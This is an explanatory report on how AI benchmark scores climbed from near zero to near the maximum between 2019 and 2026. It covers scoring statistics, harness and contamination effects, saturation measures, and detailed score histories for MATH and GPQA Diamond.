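# How AI benchmark scores rose from near zero to near the maximum, 2019 to 2026

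## What a benchmark score measures, and how a climb is dated

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be competition mathematics, science questions, visual puzzles or faults in real software, and a model's result is usually a single percentage. On several of the hardest benchmarks since 2019, the best model at launch solved only a few percent of the tasks, and later models came close to the maximum. The climb took months on some of these benchmarks and years on others.

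Five benchmarks have a public record detailed enough to follow: MATH (competition mathematics problems, 2021), GPQA (graduate-level science questions, 2023), ARC-AGI (a series of puzzle tests begun in 2019), SWE-bench (repairs to real software, 2023) and FrontierMath (research-level mathematics, 2024). Their records give evidence of how long models took to get from first successes to reliable performance, and how much computing that took. But scores also change when someone alters the test, the software around the model or the computing budget, so a fair history has to separate those effects from the models' own gains.

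Benchmark scores sometimes climbed suddenly before today's language models existed. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores from language and computer-vision benchmarks by shape. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before jumping sharply.

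### From many tasks to one percentage

The model attempts each task, a grader (usually a program, sometimes another language model) marks the attempt right or wrong, and the score is the share marked right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar tasks. The error margin on generalized accuracy is larger because a different draw of tasks could have been easier or harder.

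Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Each task therefore has its own probability of success, and the expected score is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how often each task is drawn. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which a model has a 0.2 chance of solving one task, drawn 75% of the time, and a 0.8 chance of solving another, drawn 25% of the time. The expected score is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not the model's chance of success on either task.

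The same arithmetic makes a score of 5% ambiguous. Suppose that on a benchmark of 100 tasks, Model A always solves the same five easy tasks and never solves the others, while Model B has a 5% chance of solving each task. Both have an expected score of 5%. Model A gets exactly that score on every run, but Model B's score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so 3% or 8% on a single run would not be unusual. Model B also solves mostly different tasks each time, with an average of only 0.25 tasks solved in both of two runs (100 × 0.05 × 0.05). To reach 50%, Model A has to learn to solve tasks it now always fails, while Model B has to succeed more often at tasks it already solves occasionally.

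Real models fall somewhere between the two. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports ten attempts by an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, at each of two repair tasks from the same software project. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Models with equal scores can also differ in how consistently they solve tasks. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a coding benchmark about the logic of video games, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both averaged 34.72% over three attempts, but GLM-5.2 solved 22.22% of the tasks on all three attempts and Kimi-K3 only 15.28%. One run per task cannot show this difference, so some testers also report pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N independent attempts.

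Chance also affects the score itself. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s on n right-or-wrong tasks as √(s(1 − s)/n). At 50% on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points, and the usual 95% interval runs about 4.4 points either way. The formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool, but scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of twelve configurations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, with gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between a configuration's best and worst run. Luck may therefore explain a new record that beats the old one by two or three points, but it cannot explain a rise from 5% to 50%.

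### Floor, ceiling and the conditions of a test

The chance floor is the score that guessing would earn. It is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and about 0% when the model has to write its own answer. A score of 28% is therefore barely better than guessing on a four-option test, but shows real ability on a free-form one. Guessing also raises scores in the middle of the scale. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a model that scores 50% on a four-option test can answer only a third of the questions.

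The ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could earn. Ott and colleagues point out that it can be below 100% because some examples are mislabelled. If 8 of 100 answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 92%, and a model that scores 97% is suspect because it must have matched some of the wrong keys.

Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, could explain such a score. A model trained on a competition problem and its published solution can repeat the solution without working it out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed evaluators, warns that even training on a benchmark's format can raise a score above what the model would earn on unseen material. It recommends keeping questions or answers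 private. NIST (2026) has started a programme along these lines, in which developers volunteer their models for tests on blind data in a sealed environment.

A benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which many papers call a scaffold. It includes the model's tools, memory, retries and limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used about 65 times as many input tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found a larger gap with the coding model Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% in their own minimal harness and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. They averaged over ten runs, so luck explains little of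 the difference.

How much the harness matters in general is less clear. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one benchmark on which changing the harness moved the score by up to 4.9 points and changing the model moved it by up to 16.8. It also reports a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, and finds that a harness that helps one model may hurt another. So changes of model probably account for most of a long climb, but a single step in the curve could come almost entirely from the harness.

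Training compute is the number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Inference compute is the amount the model uses to answer, which testers often report as dollars or tokens per task. A tester who lets the same model write ten times as many tokens per problem raises inference compute tenfold, and the score may rise without a new model.

Inference compute became much more important with reasoning models. Developers train these models to write out a long chain of working before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it solves a problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, both from September 2024, as the first reasoning models. The best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.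 Many reasoning models have an adjustable effort setting, and more effort generally raises both the score and the cost, so a score is hard to interpret without its setting.

### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation. For example, five models that all score about 30% on a sound test have stagnated, and a new training method may separate them again, while five models at 97% have probably saturated the test. The definition does not include human performance, since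 models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. When they estimate the noise, they use the square root of the number of tasks in place of the number itself, so that the largest benchmarks don't dominate.

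That choice matters a good deal for any one benchmark. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%. Using the square root of the number of tasks, the index is 0.90, which falls in the paper's "very high" band. Using all 500 tasks, it is 0.10, which the paper calls "low". Across the 60 benchmarks the paper studied, nearly half of them saturated by the default measure, switching between the two settings hardly changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. In the example, 80% would be the true ceiling if a fifth of the tasks were faulty but far below it if all of them were sound, so judging a single benchmark requires an audit of its tasks.

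### Three dates for each climb

This report dates each climb by three landmarks. The starting score is the best score published at or near the benchmark's launch. Halfway is the first published score of at least 50%, and near ceiling is the first of at least 90%. For each landmark, the report gives the month, the model and who measured the score.

A record of a benchmark score should include who measured it, because developers tend to report higher scores than outsiders obtain. For versions of GPT-5 on software repair, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists a developer-reported score of 80.0% and a best open-source result of 72.8%, though differences in version and settings make the two hard to compare.

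The thresholds are arbitrary round numbers. Models reach 50% early on a four-option test because guessing alone scores about 25%. If more than a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, a sound solver can't reach 90%, so progress has to be judged against the highest achievable score. Dates based on record scores also tend to be slightly early, because a record is the best of many attempts by many models, and a model whose true rate is 49% has a fair chance of scoring 50% in a given run.

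Missing scores, by contrast, can make a landmark's date too late. A landmark is dated to the month in which the evidence became public, and some model may have had the ability earlier. Developers stop publishing results on old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes, for example, that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. A developer may drop a test because it is saturated, but cost or marketing can also be the reason.

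### Two ways of counting models

A climb can be measured in months or by the number of models between two landmarks. There are two sensible ways to count the models. One is to count model generations, where each generation is a new flagship that replaces the same developer's previous flagship. The other is to count record-setting models, which are models from any developer that raised the best published score on the benchmark.

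Counting model generations takes judgement even within one company. Epoch AI has compared OpenAI's models by major version (GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5), which makes GPT-4 to GPT-5 a single step. But OpenAI released o1 and o3 between the two, and both count as flagships under the definition above. On three tests, Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and used a later version, so the gains it shows on those tests are a lower bound.

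The two counts stayed close together while one model led the field. GPT-4 held the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Several developers now release flagships within weeks of each other, and each may raise the record a little before the next one arrives. In the seven months from September 2024, o1-mini, o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each set a new high on the index, according to Epoch AI's list. Someone who followed only OpenAI's flagships would count one change of generation in that time, from o1 to o3. The number of record-setting models in a climb therefore grows with the number of competitors, even if progress is no faster, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many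 months the climb took.

A smooth curve on a chart can distort both counts and dates by joining scores from different subsets of the tasks, versions of the benchmark or harnesses. Akhtar and colleagues met this problem in their own data, because one benchmark may have several leaderboards with different set-ups, and benchmarks change as their makers revise the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a separate software test, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. A chart with those two scores in sequence would show a rise of 9.5 points with no change of model. The histories of the five benchmarks mark each such join, and a landmark reached on one side does not count for the other.

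## MATH: competition problems, 2021 to 2024

The MATH dataset holds 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions in the United States, each with a full written solution. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) splits them into 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for middle-school pupils, are often level 1. Problems from the AIME, an exam for pupils who did well in earlier rounds, are level 5.

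A model must write its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the answer key. The program accepts some equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and otherwise requires an exact match. Random guessing would therefore score about 0%.

One problem gives two positive numbers a > b with ab = 8 and asks for the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b). Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, the numerator equals (a − b)² + 16. With d = a − b, the fraction becomes d + 16/d. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the smallest value is 2√16 = 8, reached at d = 4. The algebra is easy, and the hard part is seeing that a² + b² should be rewritten in terms of a − b. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, also gave 8 as its boxed answer, after a string of nonsensical inequalities. The grading program checks only the boxed answer, so it gives both solutions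 full marks.

For a human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%). These scores are rough because each student had only 20 problems, which gives a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points on a score of 90%.

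### The first scores and a forecast about size

The best score at launch was 6.9%, from a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on AMPS, their 23-gigabyte collection of mathematics exercises, and then on the MATH training problems. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%, but OpenAI did not let outsiders train it further, so the researchers instead showed it eight example problems with answers. Comparing sizes is fairer within GPT-2, where models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%.

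Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a 15-fold increase, added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. If every further tenfold increase added the same amount, getting from 6.9% to 40% would take another 26 of them, for a model with about 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same figure, called it impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

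Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on AMPS did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had not, so the right training text could make up for a large difference in size. When the largest GPT-2 wrote out a solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes led to errors in later steps. They thought that written solutions might still help once models made fewer such mistakes.

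### Minerva and majority voting

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a family of Google models that raised the record on MATH above 50% in June 2022. Google built Minerva from PaLM, its general language model. The largest version of PaLM had 540 billion parameters, 360 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and scored 8.8% on MATH. The 2021 trend line gives about 10% for a model of that size, so the forecast was roughly right about the effect of size alone.

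Minerva is PaLM after further training on 38.5 billion tokens of mostly technical text, about half from web pages with formulas and half from scientific papers. The researchers kept the formulas intact when they cleaned the web pages. With one answer per problem, the largest Minerva scored 33.6%, 24.8 points more than PaLM at the same size. A Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored 27.6%, three times the score of that much larger PaLM.

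Majority voting raised the largest Minerva model's score by another 16.7 points, to 50.3%. The model attempts each problem 64 times, and its most common final answer is the one scored. Voting works because wrong attempts tend to give different answers, while correct attempts all give the same one.

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one, a vote among N samples picks it with probability at least 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²), where p₁ is the probability of the correct answer and pₖ is the probability of wrong answer k. This bound approaches 1 as N grows. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seven wrong answers, at 10% each, a vote of 64 samples is right at least 77% of the time. Voting doesn't help when one wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. If the correct answer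 has a probability of 20% and one wrong answer has 40%, the matching bound shows that a vote of 64 samples is right at most 11% of the time, compared with 20% for a single attempt.

That sets a limit on voting, and Minerva came close to it. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 samples already gave 97% of the accuracy they could get from many more. For the 62-billion-parameter model, voting among 256 samples scored 43.4%, but at least one of the 256 had the correct answer on 84.5% of the problems. Some of those correct answers followed faulty reasoning, and after allowing for them the researchers put the real figure above 68%. So by 2022 a mid-sized model could produce a sound solution to about two thirds of the problems, but for many of them voting failed to select it.

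### GPT-4 and better ways to choose an answer

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists three scores for it without tools: 42.2% in its basic form, 50.4% when it wrote out its steps, and 53.9% with a method that feeds the model's earlier answers back to it as hints. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI had included part of the MATH training set in GPT-4's training data. The training set is meant for this, but Minerva had no such help, so the comparison somewhat favors GPT-4.

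In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a reward model, to rank them so that the best could be chosen. They used process supervision, in which people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. From about 800,000 labelled steps, the reward model learned to estimate the probability that a step is correct. A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities, so a single doubtful step lowers the whole score. For example, three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 give 0.56. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, trains the reward model only on whether the final answer is right, so it also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

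The top-ranked solution was correct on 78.2% of the problems. Process supervision beat both outcome supervision and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Lightman and colleagues also tested the methods on 234 exam questions released after GPT-4's training data was compiled. The process-supervised model chose correctly on 72.9% of these questions, compared with 61.3% for majority voting.

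One of the examples chosen for display in "Let's Verify Step by Step" shows how the reward model can beat a vote. The task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. GPT-4 solved it in about 0.1% of its attempts, so about two of 1,860 attempts should be correct. Those two would almost certainly lose a vote, but the reward model ranked a correct solution first.

In August 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported a higher score with GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that can write Python code, run it and read the result. It scored 69.7% with one solution per problem, 19.3 points more than GPT-4 reasoning only in words. Allowing one block of code added 6.9 points over forbidding code. Letting the model run code without a limit added more, because it could change its approach after an error or an implausible result. OpenAI had also updated the model, so code may not explain the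 whole 19.3-point gain.

Two further steps raised the score without a new model. Zhou and colleagues first asked the model to check its final answer by running more code, which brought the score to 73.5%. Checking in words did not change the score. They then took a weighted vote among 16 solutions per problem, counting answers that had passed their check for more than those that had failed or that the model could not check. This brought the score to 84.3%, double GPT-4's original 42.2% within one model generation, with much of the gain coming from the harness and the number of samples. The test was now different from the one given to Minerva, which had no tools, and to the students in 2021, who had to calculate by hand.

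### The 500-problem subset

The 78.2% for process supervision comes from a smaller test than the other scores so far. Lightman and colleagues needed many problems for their labellers, and they worried that the reward model would memorize the 7,500 training problems instead of learning to judge solutions. So they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set and tested on the remaining 500. They chose the 500 at random, and the mix of subjects and difficulty closely matches that of the full test set. Later papers call this subset MATH-500.

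A random subset is fair on average but noisier. At a score of 78%, the standard error is 1.9 points on 500 problems and 0.6 points on 5,000. The bigger difficulty is that Lightman and colleagues published their labelled solutions, including those to the 4,500 former test problems. A model trained on this release has seen most of the original test set, so its score on all 5,000 problems will be too high by an unknown amount. The 500 problems are therefore the safer test for models built after May 2023, but the earlier records are on the full set, so the curve combines results from two test sets.

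### o1 and the last stretch

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, gives single-answer scores of 60.3% for GPT-4o (OpenAI's flagship at the time), 85.5% for o1-preview and 94.8% for o1. The 34.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 did not rely on voting among several answers. While working through a problem, o1 could correct mistakes and drop an approach that wasn't leading anywhere. Arguably, it did within a single answer much of what reward models and repeated sampling had done before. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest computing setting, and only the weaker o1-preview was available to users on the day of the announcement. Scores on several other benchmarks also jumped with o1.

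The 94.8% probably comes from the 500-problem subset that OpenAI researchers created. With 500 problems, the 95% confidence interval is about 93% to 97%, so the score is above 90% even after allowing for luck in the choice of problems.

Scores on the hardest problems rose even more steeply. According to an article in Mint from October 2026, OpenAI's top model solved 23% of the hardest problems on a test of high-school competition mathematics in mid-2023, and its flagship model solved 95% by the end of 2024. The article does not name the test, but the problems are probably those at level 5 of MATH. If so, the late-2024 model would very likely have scored above 90% on the full test set too, since the other levels are easier.

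### Memorised problems and faulty answer keys

Many MATH problems and their solutions are on the web, so memorization could explain some of the rise in scores. To test this for Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the most agreement among its samples, and found none. They also reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. When they discarded the model's solutions that closely resembled the official ones, the voting score held up. This is fairly good evidence against memorization in Minerva, though the test with altered problems used a small sample of 20.

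The evidence against contamination is weaker for later models. Lightman and colleagues filtered MATH problems out of their extra training data but could not rule out rephrased copies, and they acknowledged that contamination might have raised their score slightly. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports much stronger signs of contamination in small open models. Its contamination score, which is meant to detect memorised test text, was 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, against about 15% for an older comparison model, Pythia-1.4B. None of these models set a record on MATH, and o1 was not among them. Still, the result is a reason to distrust small differences between recent scores.

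The papers that reported record scores do not estimate how many of MATH's answer keys are wrong. If o1 did not memorise the answers, its score implies that at most about 5% of the keys in its test are faulty, or about 7% after allowing for sampling error. The grading programs also make mistakes, and they differed from one paper to the next. Lewkowycz and colleagues used algebra software that recognises 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number, while the 2021 program used a list of formatting rules.

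### Landmarks

| Published | System | One answer per problem | Chosen from several answers | Test problems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | – | 5,000 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| June 2022 | Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 33.6% | 50.3% (vote of 64) | 5,000 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 with process supervision | – | 78.2% (best of 1,860) | 500 | Lightman and colleagues |
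| August 2023 | GPT-4, steps in words | 50.4% | – | 5,000 | Zhou and colleagues |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 Code Interpreter with self-checking | 73.5% | 84.3% (weighted vote of 16) | 5,000 | Zhou and colleagues |
| September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | – | probably 500 | OpenAI |

GPT-2 scored 6.9% in March 2021, in a test by the benchmark's creators. Minerva reached the halfway mark 15 months later, in June 2022, with 50.3% in Google's own test. That score relied on voting among multiple answers to each problem, and it is so close to the halfway mark that chance could have put it on either side. With one answer per problem, GPT-4 reached halfway in a result published by August 2023, 29 months after the start. o1 came near the ceiling in September 2024, 42 months after the start, with a score of 94.8% that OpenAI measured itself, probably on the 500-problem version of the test. September 2024 is best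 read as the date for a single answer, because a system that chose among many samples had already reached 84.3% a year earlier, and such a system may have passed 90% somewhat before o1.

OpenAI's climb on MATH took two model generations if only GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 count as flagships, and four if GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also count. GPT-3 was OpenAI's flagship when the benchmark launched, although the smaller GPT-2 held the record. At least three models later raised the record: Minerva, GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 raised it several times when used with different methods, so there were far more records than models that set them.

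MATH is no longer useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI said so in its o1 announcement and reported results on the 2024 AIME exams instead, where GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Epoch AI still includes MATH's level 5 problems in its Capabilities Index, along with a mock AIME and the research-level FrontierMath. A newer test, *MathNet* (2026), has 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 69.3%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page lists a September 2026 benchmark of 68 problems that were unsolved when they were chosen. MATH is also used in research on contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained language models from scratch on text deliberately mixed with copies of the MATH test set.

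## GPQA: graduate science questions, 2023 to 2026

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released it in November 2023. "Google-proof" means that a skilled person with a search engine should still struggle to find the answer.

GPQA questions have four options each, so random guessing gives an average score of 25%, compared with about 0% on MATH. The first GPQA scores therefore look much better than the first MATH scores, and a fair comparison of how scores rose on the two benchmarks has to correct for guessing.

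### How specialists wrote and checked the questions

Specialists wrote the questions in their own fields. Other specialists, who held or were working towards a PhD in the same field, then answered them, as did skilled people from outside the field. The outsiders could search the web freely and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. The specialists' figure rises to 74% after discounting errors identified later.

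If specialists keep disagreeing with the answer key, the question may be unclear or the key wrong. If non-experts do well, the answer is too easy to look up or work out. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that did best on both counts. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Vals AI, the expert validators answered these questions correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. Most developers and outside testers now report scores on Diamond, and all the model scores below are for that subset.

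The human scores of 65% and 34% describe the wider set, not the 198 Diamond questions, although people often quote them for Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent leaderboard, lists them next to the Diamond questions. Since Diamond favours questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong, specialists should score above 65% on it and outsiders below 34%. A model that scores 70% on Diamond does not necessarily outperform people with PhDs.

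### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of s = k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, the best result at the time. Correcting the score so that random guessing counts as zero gives (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.187, equivalent to answering fewer than one question in five correctly without guessing. On the same scale, the outsiders' 34% on the full set becomes 12% and the specialists' 65% becomes 53%. Epoch AI makes the same adjustment before it adds a multiple-choice benchmark to its Capabilities Index.

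On the corrected scale, a model needs a raw score of 62.5% to reach halfway and 92.5% to come near the maximum. Each raw point counts for 1.33 corrected points, so any error in the raw score is a third larger on the corrected scale.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but models can also have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but can't choose between the other two, scores 50%. The correction turns that into 33%, although the model can't reliably answer any question. So a corrected score in the middle of the scale probably overstates how many questions a model can solve.

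The floor of 25% also applies only to models that answer in the required format. Epoch AI gives credit only when a model states its choice as a letter in that format, and a few weak models scored below chance because they often failed to do so. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, which the formula converts to −13%. Formatting is unlikely to matter much for record-setting models.

### The records from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

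Most record-setting models have both a score reported by the developer and one measured by Epoch AI. Epoch AI uses the same prompt for every model, without worked examples, and averages 16 runs for most of them.

| Released | Model | Developer's figure | Corrected | Epoch AI's run | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% (GPQA's creators) | 19% | 31% | 8% |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | 34% | 47% | 29% |
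| December 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | 70% | 77% | 69% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 87.7% or 83.4% | 84% or 78% | 82% | 76% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 95% | 95.8% | 94% |

The starting score is uncertain. Epoch AI measured 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, eight points below the launch figure, and 42% for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks before GPQA came out. Corrected for guessing, the 42% becomes 23%, so the best model available at launch could probably answer about a fifth of the questions.

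Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% within four months of GPQA's launch, according to the glossary site AI-Radar, whose figures appear to be the developers' own. Corrected for guessing, that is about a third of the questions. Progress over the following months was moderate, with Epoch AI's best score rising to 49% with GPT-4o in May 2024 and 54% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June.

The largest jump came with reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with scores of 77.3% on GPQA and 94.8% on MATH. In Epoch AI's runs, the full o1, which OpenAI released that December, scored 76% and 77%. The early versions scored lower, with o1-preview at 50% and the smaller o1-mini at 62%, or just under 50% after correction for guessing.

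Some models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, which makes it easier to isolate what the reasoning adds. Vals AI measured 67.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it and 75.3% with it, or 57% and 67% after correction, a gain of about ten corrected points. The corrected gap between o1 and the models before it was about three times as large, but o1 also differed from them in other ways.

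Sources give different scores for OpenAI's o3. AI-Radar lists 87.7%, which appears to be from OpenAI's preview of the model in December 2024, four months before release. Steel.dev, a leaderboard site, quotes 83.4% from OpenAI's own test suite for o3 at high effort. The lower figure is the better guide to the model that people could use, because it is closer to the 82% that Epoch AI measured and the 84% that Vals AI measured. In Epoch AI's runs, o3 was behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84% in March 2025, and xAI's Grok 4, which reached 87% in July.

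Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Wizwand's *STEM Reasoning on GPQA-Diamond (Pass@1)* lists its score as 91.9%, which appears to be Google's figure. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives 93%, and Vals AI measured 91.7%. All three raw scores are above 90%, but only Epoch AI's stays above 90% after correction. Google's figure corresponds to 182 correct answers out of 198, two fewer than the 184 needed for a corrected score of 90%.

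### When a developer and an outside tester disagree

The clearest disagreement is over the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI obtained a mean of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of error of 3 points. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 53% and 40%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI attributes it to differences in test settings but can't say which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (which controls how much a model's word choice varies).

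Gaps that large seem to be rare. Epoch AI later compared published scores with its own runs for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Epoch AI had also considered whether developers were raising their scores by voting among several answers, as Google had done with Minerva on MATH, and found no sign of it.

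Developers' scores may still be slightly high. One of the eight figures, for Mistral Large, came from a third party. Of the seven that developers reported, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was about 1.1 points. That is too small to matter for most of the rise in scores. It could change the month in which a model passes 92.5%, but for Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI's score is the higher one.

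### Faulty questions and the ceiling

An answer key can be wrong even when two experts agree with it. If an unclear question gives each expert an even chance of picking the option in the key, both will pick it a quarter of the time. Some faulty questions could therefore have ended up in Diamond.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected correct and flawed solutions to hard questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems. Its expert checkers marked 7 of the 198 Diamond questions as unreliable. If the answer keys to all seven are wrong, a perfect solver would score 191/198, or 96.5%.

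Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys by analyzing the answers of 114 models, without using experts. For each question, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of choosing the answer in the key. One curve assumes that an arbitrarily strong model always chooses that answer, and the other assumes that it never does. Stronger models choose the answer in the key more often if the question is sound, but often choose it less if the key is wrong, so the method flags a question if the second curve fits better.

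Land and Bikel fitted curves to 165 Diamond questions after dropping those that gave their method no information, such as questions that every model answered the same way. They flagged six, on which strong models tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. Across all seven benchmarks in the study, a strong language model judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. But the GPQA questions were too specialised for this check, so Land and Bikel treated their answer keys as correct. The six may be faulty, or they may be sound questions that mislead even the best models.

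The two lists are about the same length, but it isn't clear how much they overlap. If they shared no questions and every answer key on both were wrong, 13 questions would be faulty and the ceiling would be 93.4%. GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% is about 190 correct answers, so it would have had to match at least five of the 13 wrong keys. That's unlikely, which suggests that the lists overlap or that some of the keys are right. A ceiling of about 96% to 97% fits the evidence better.

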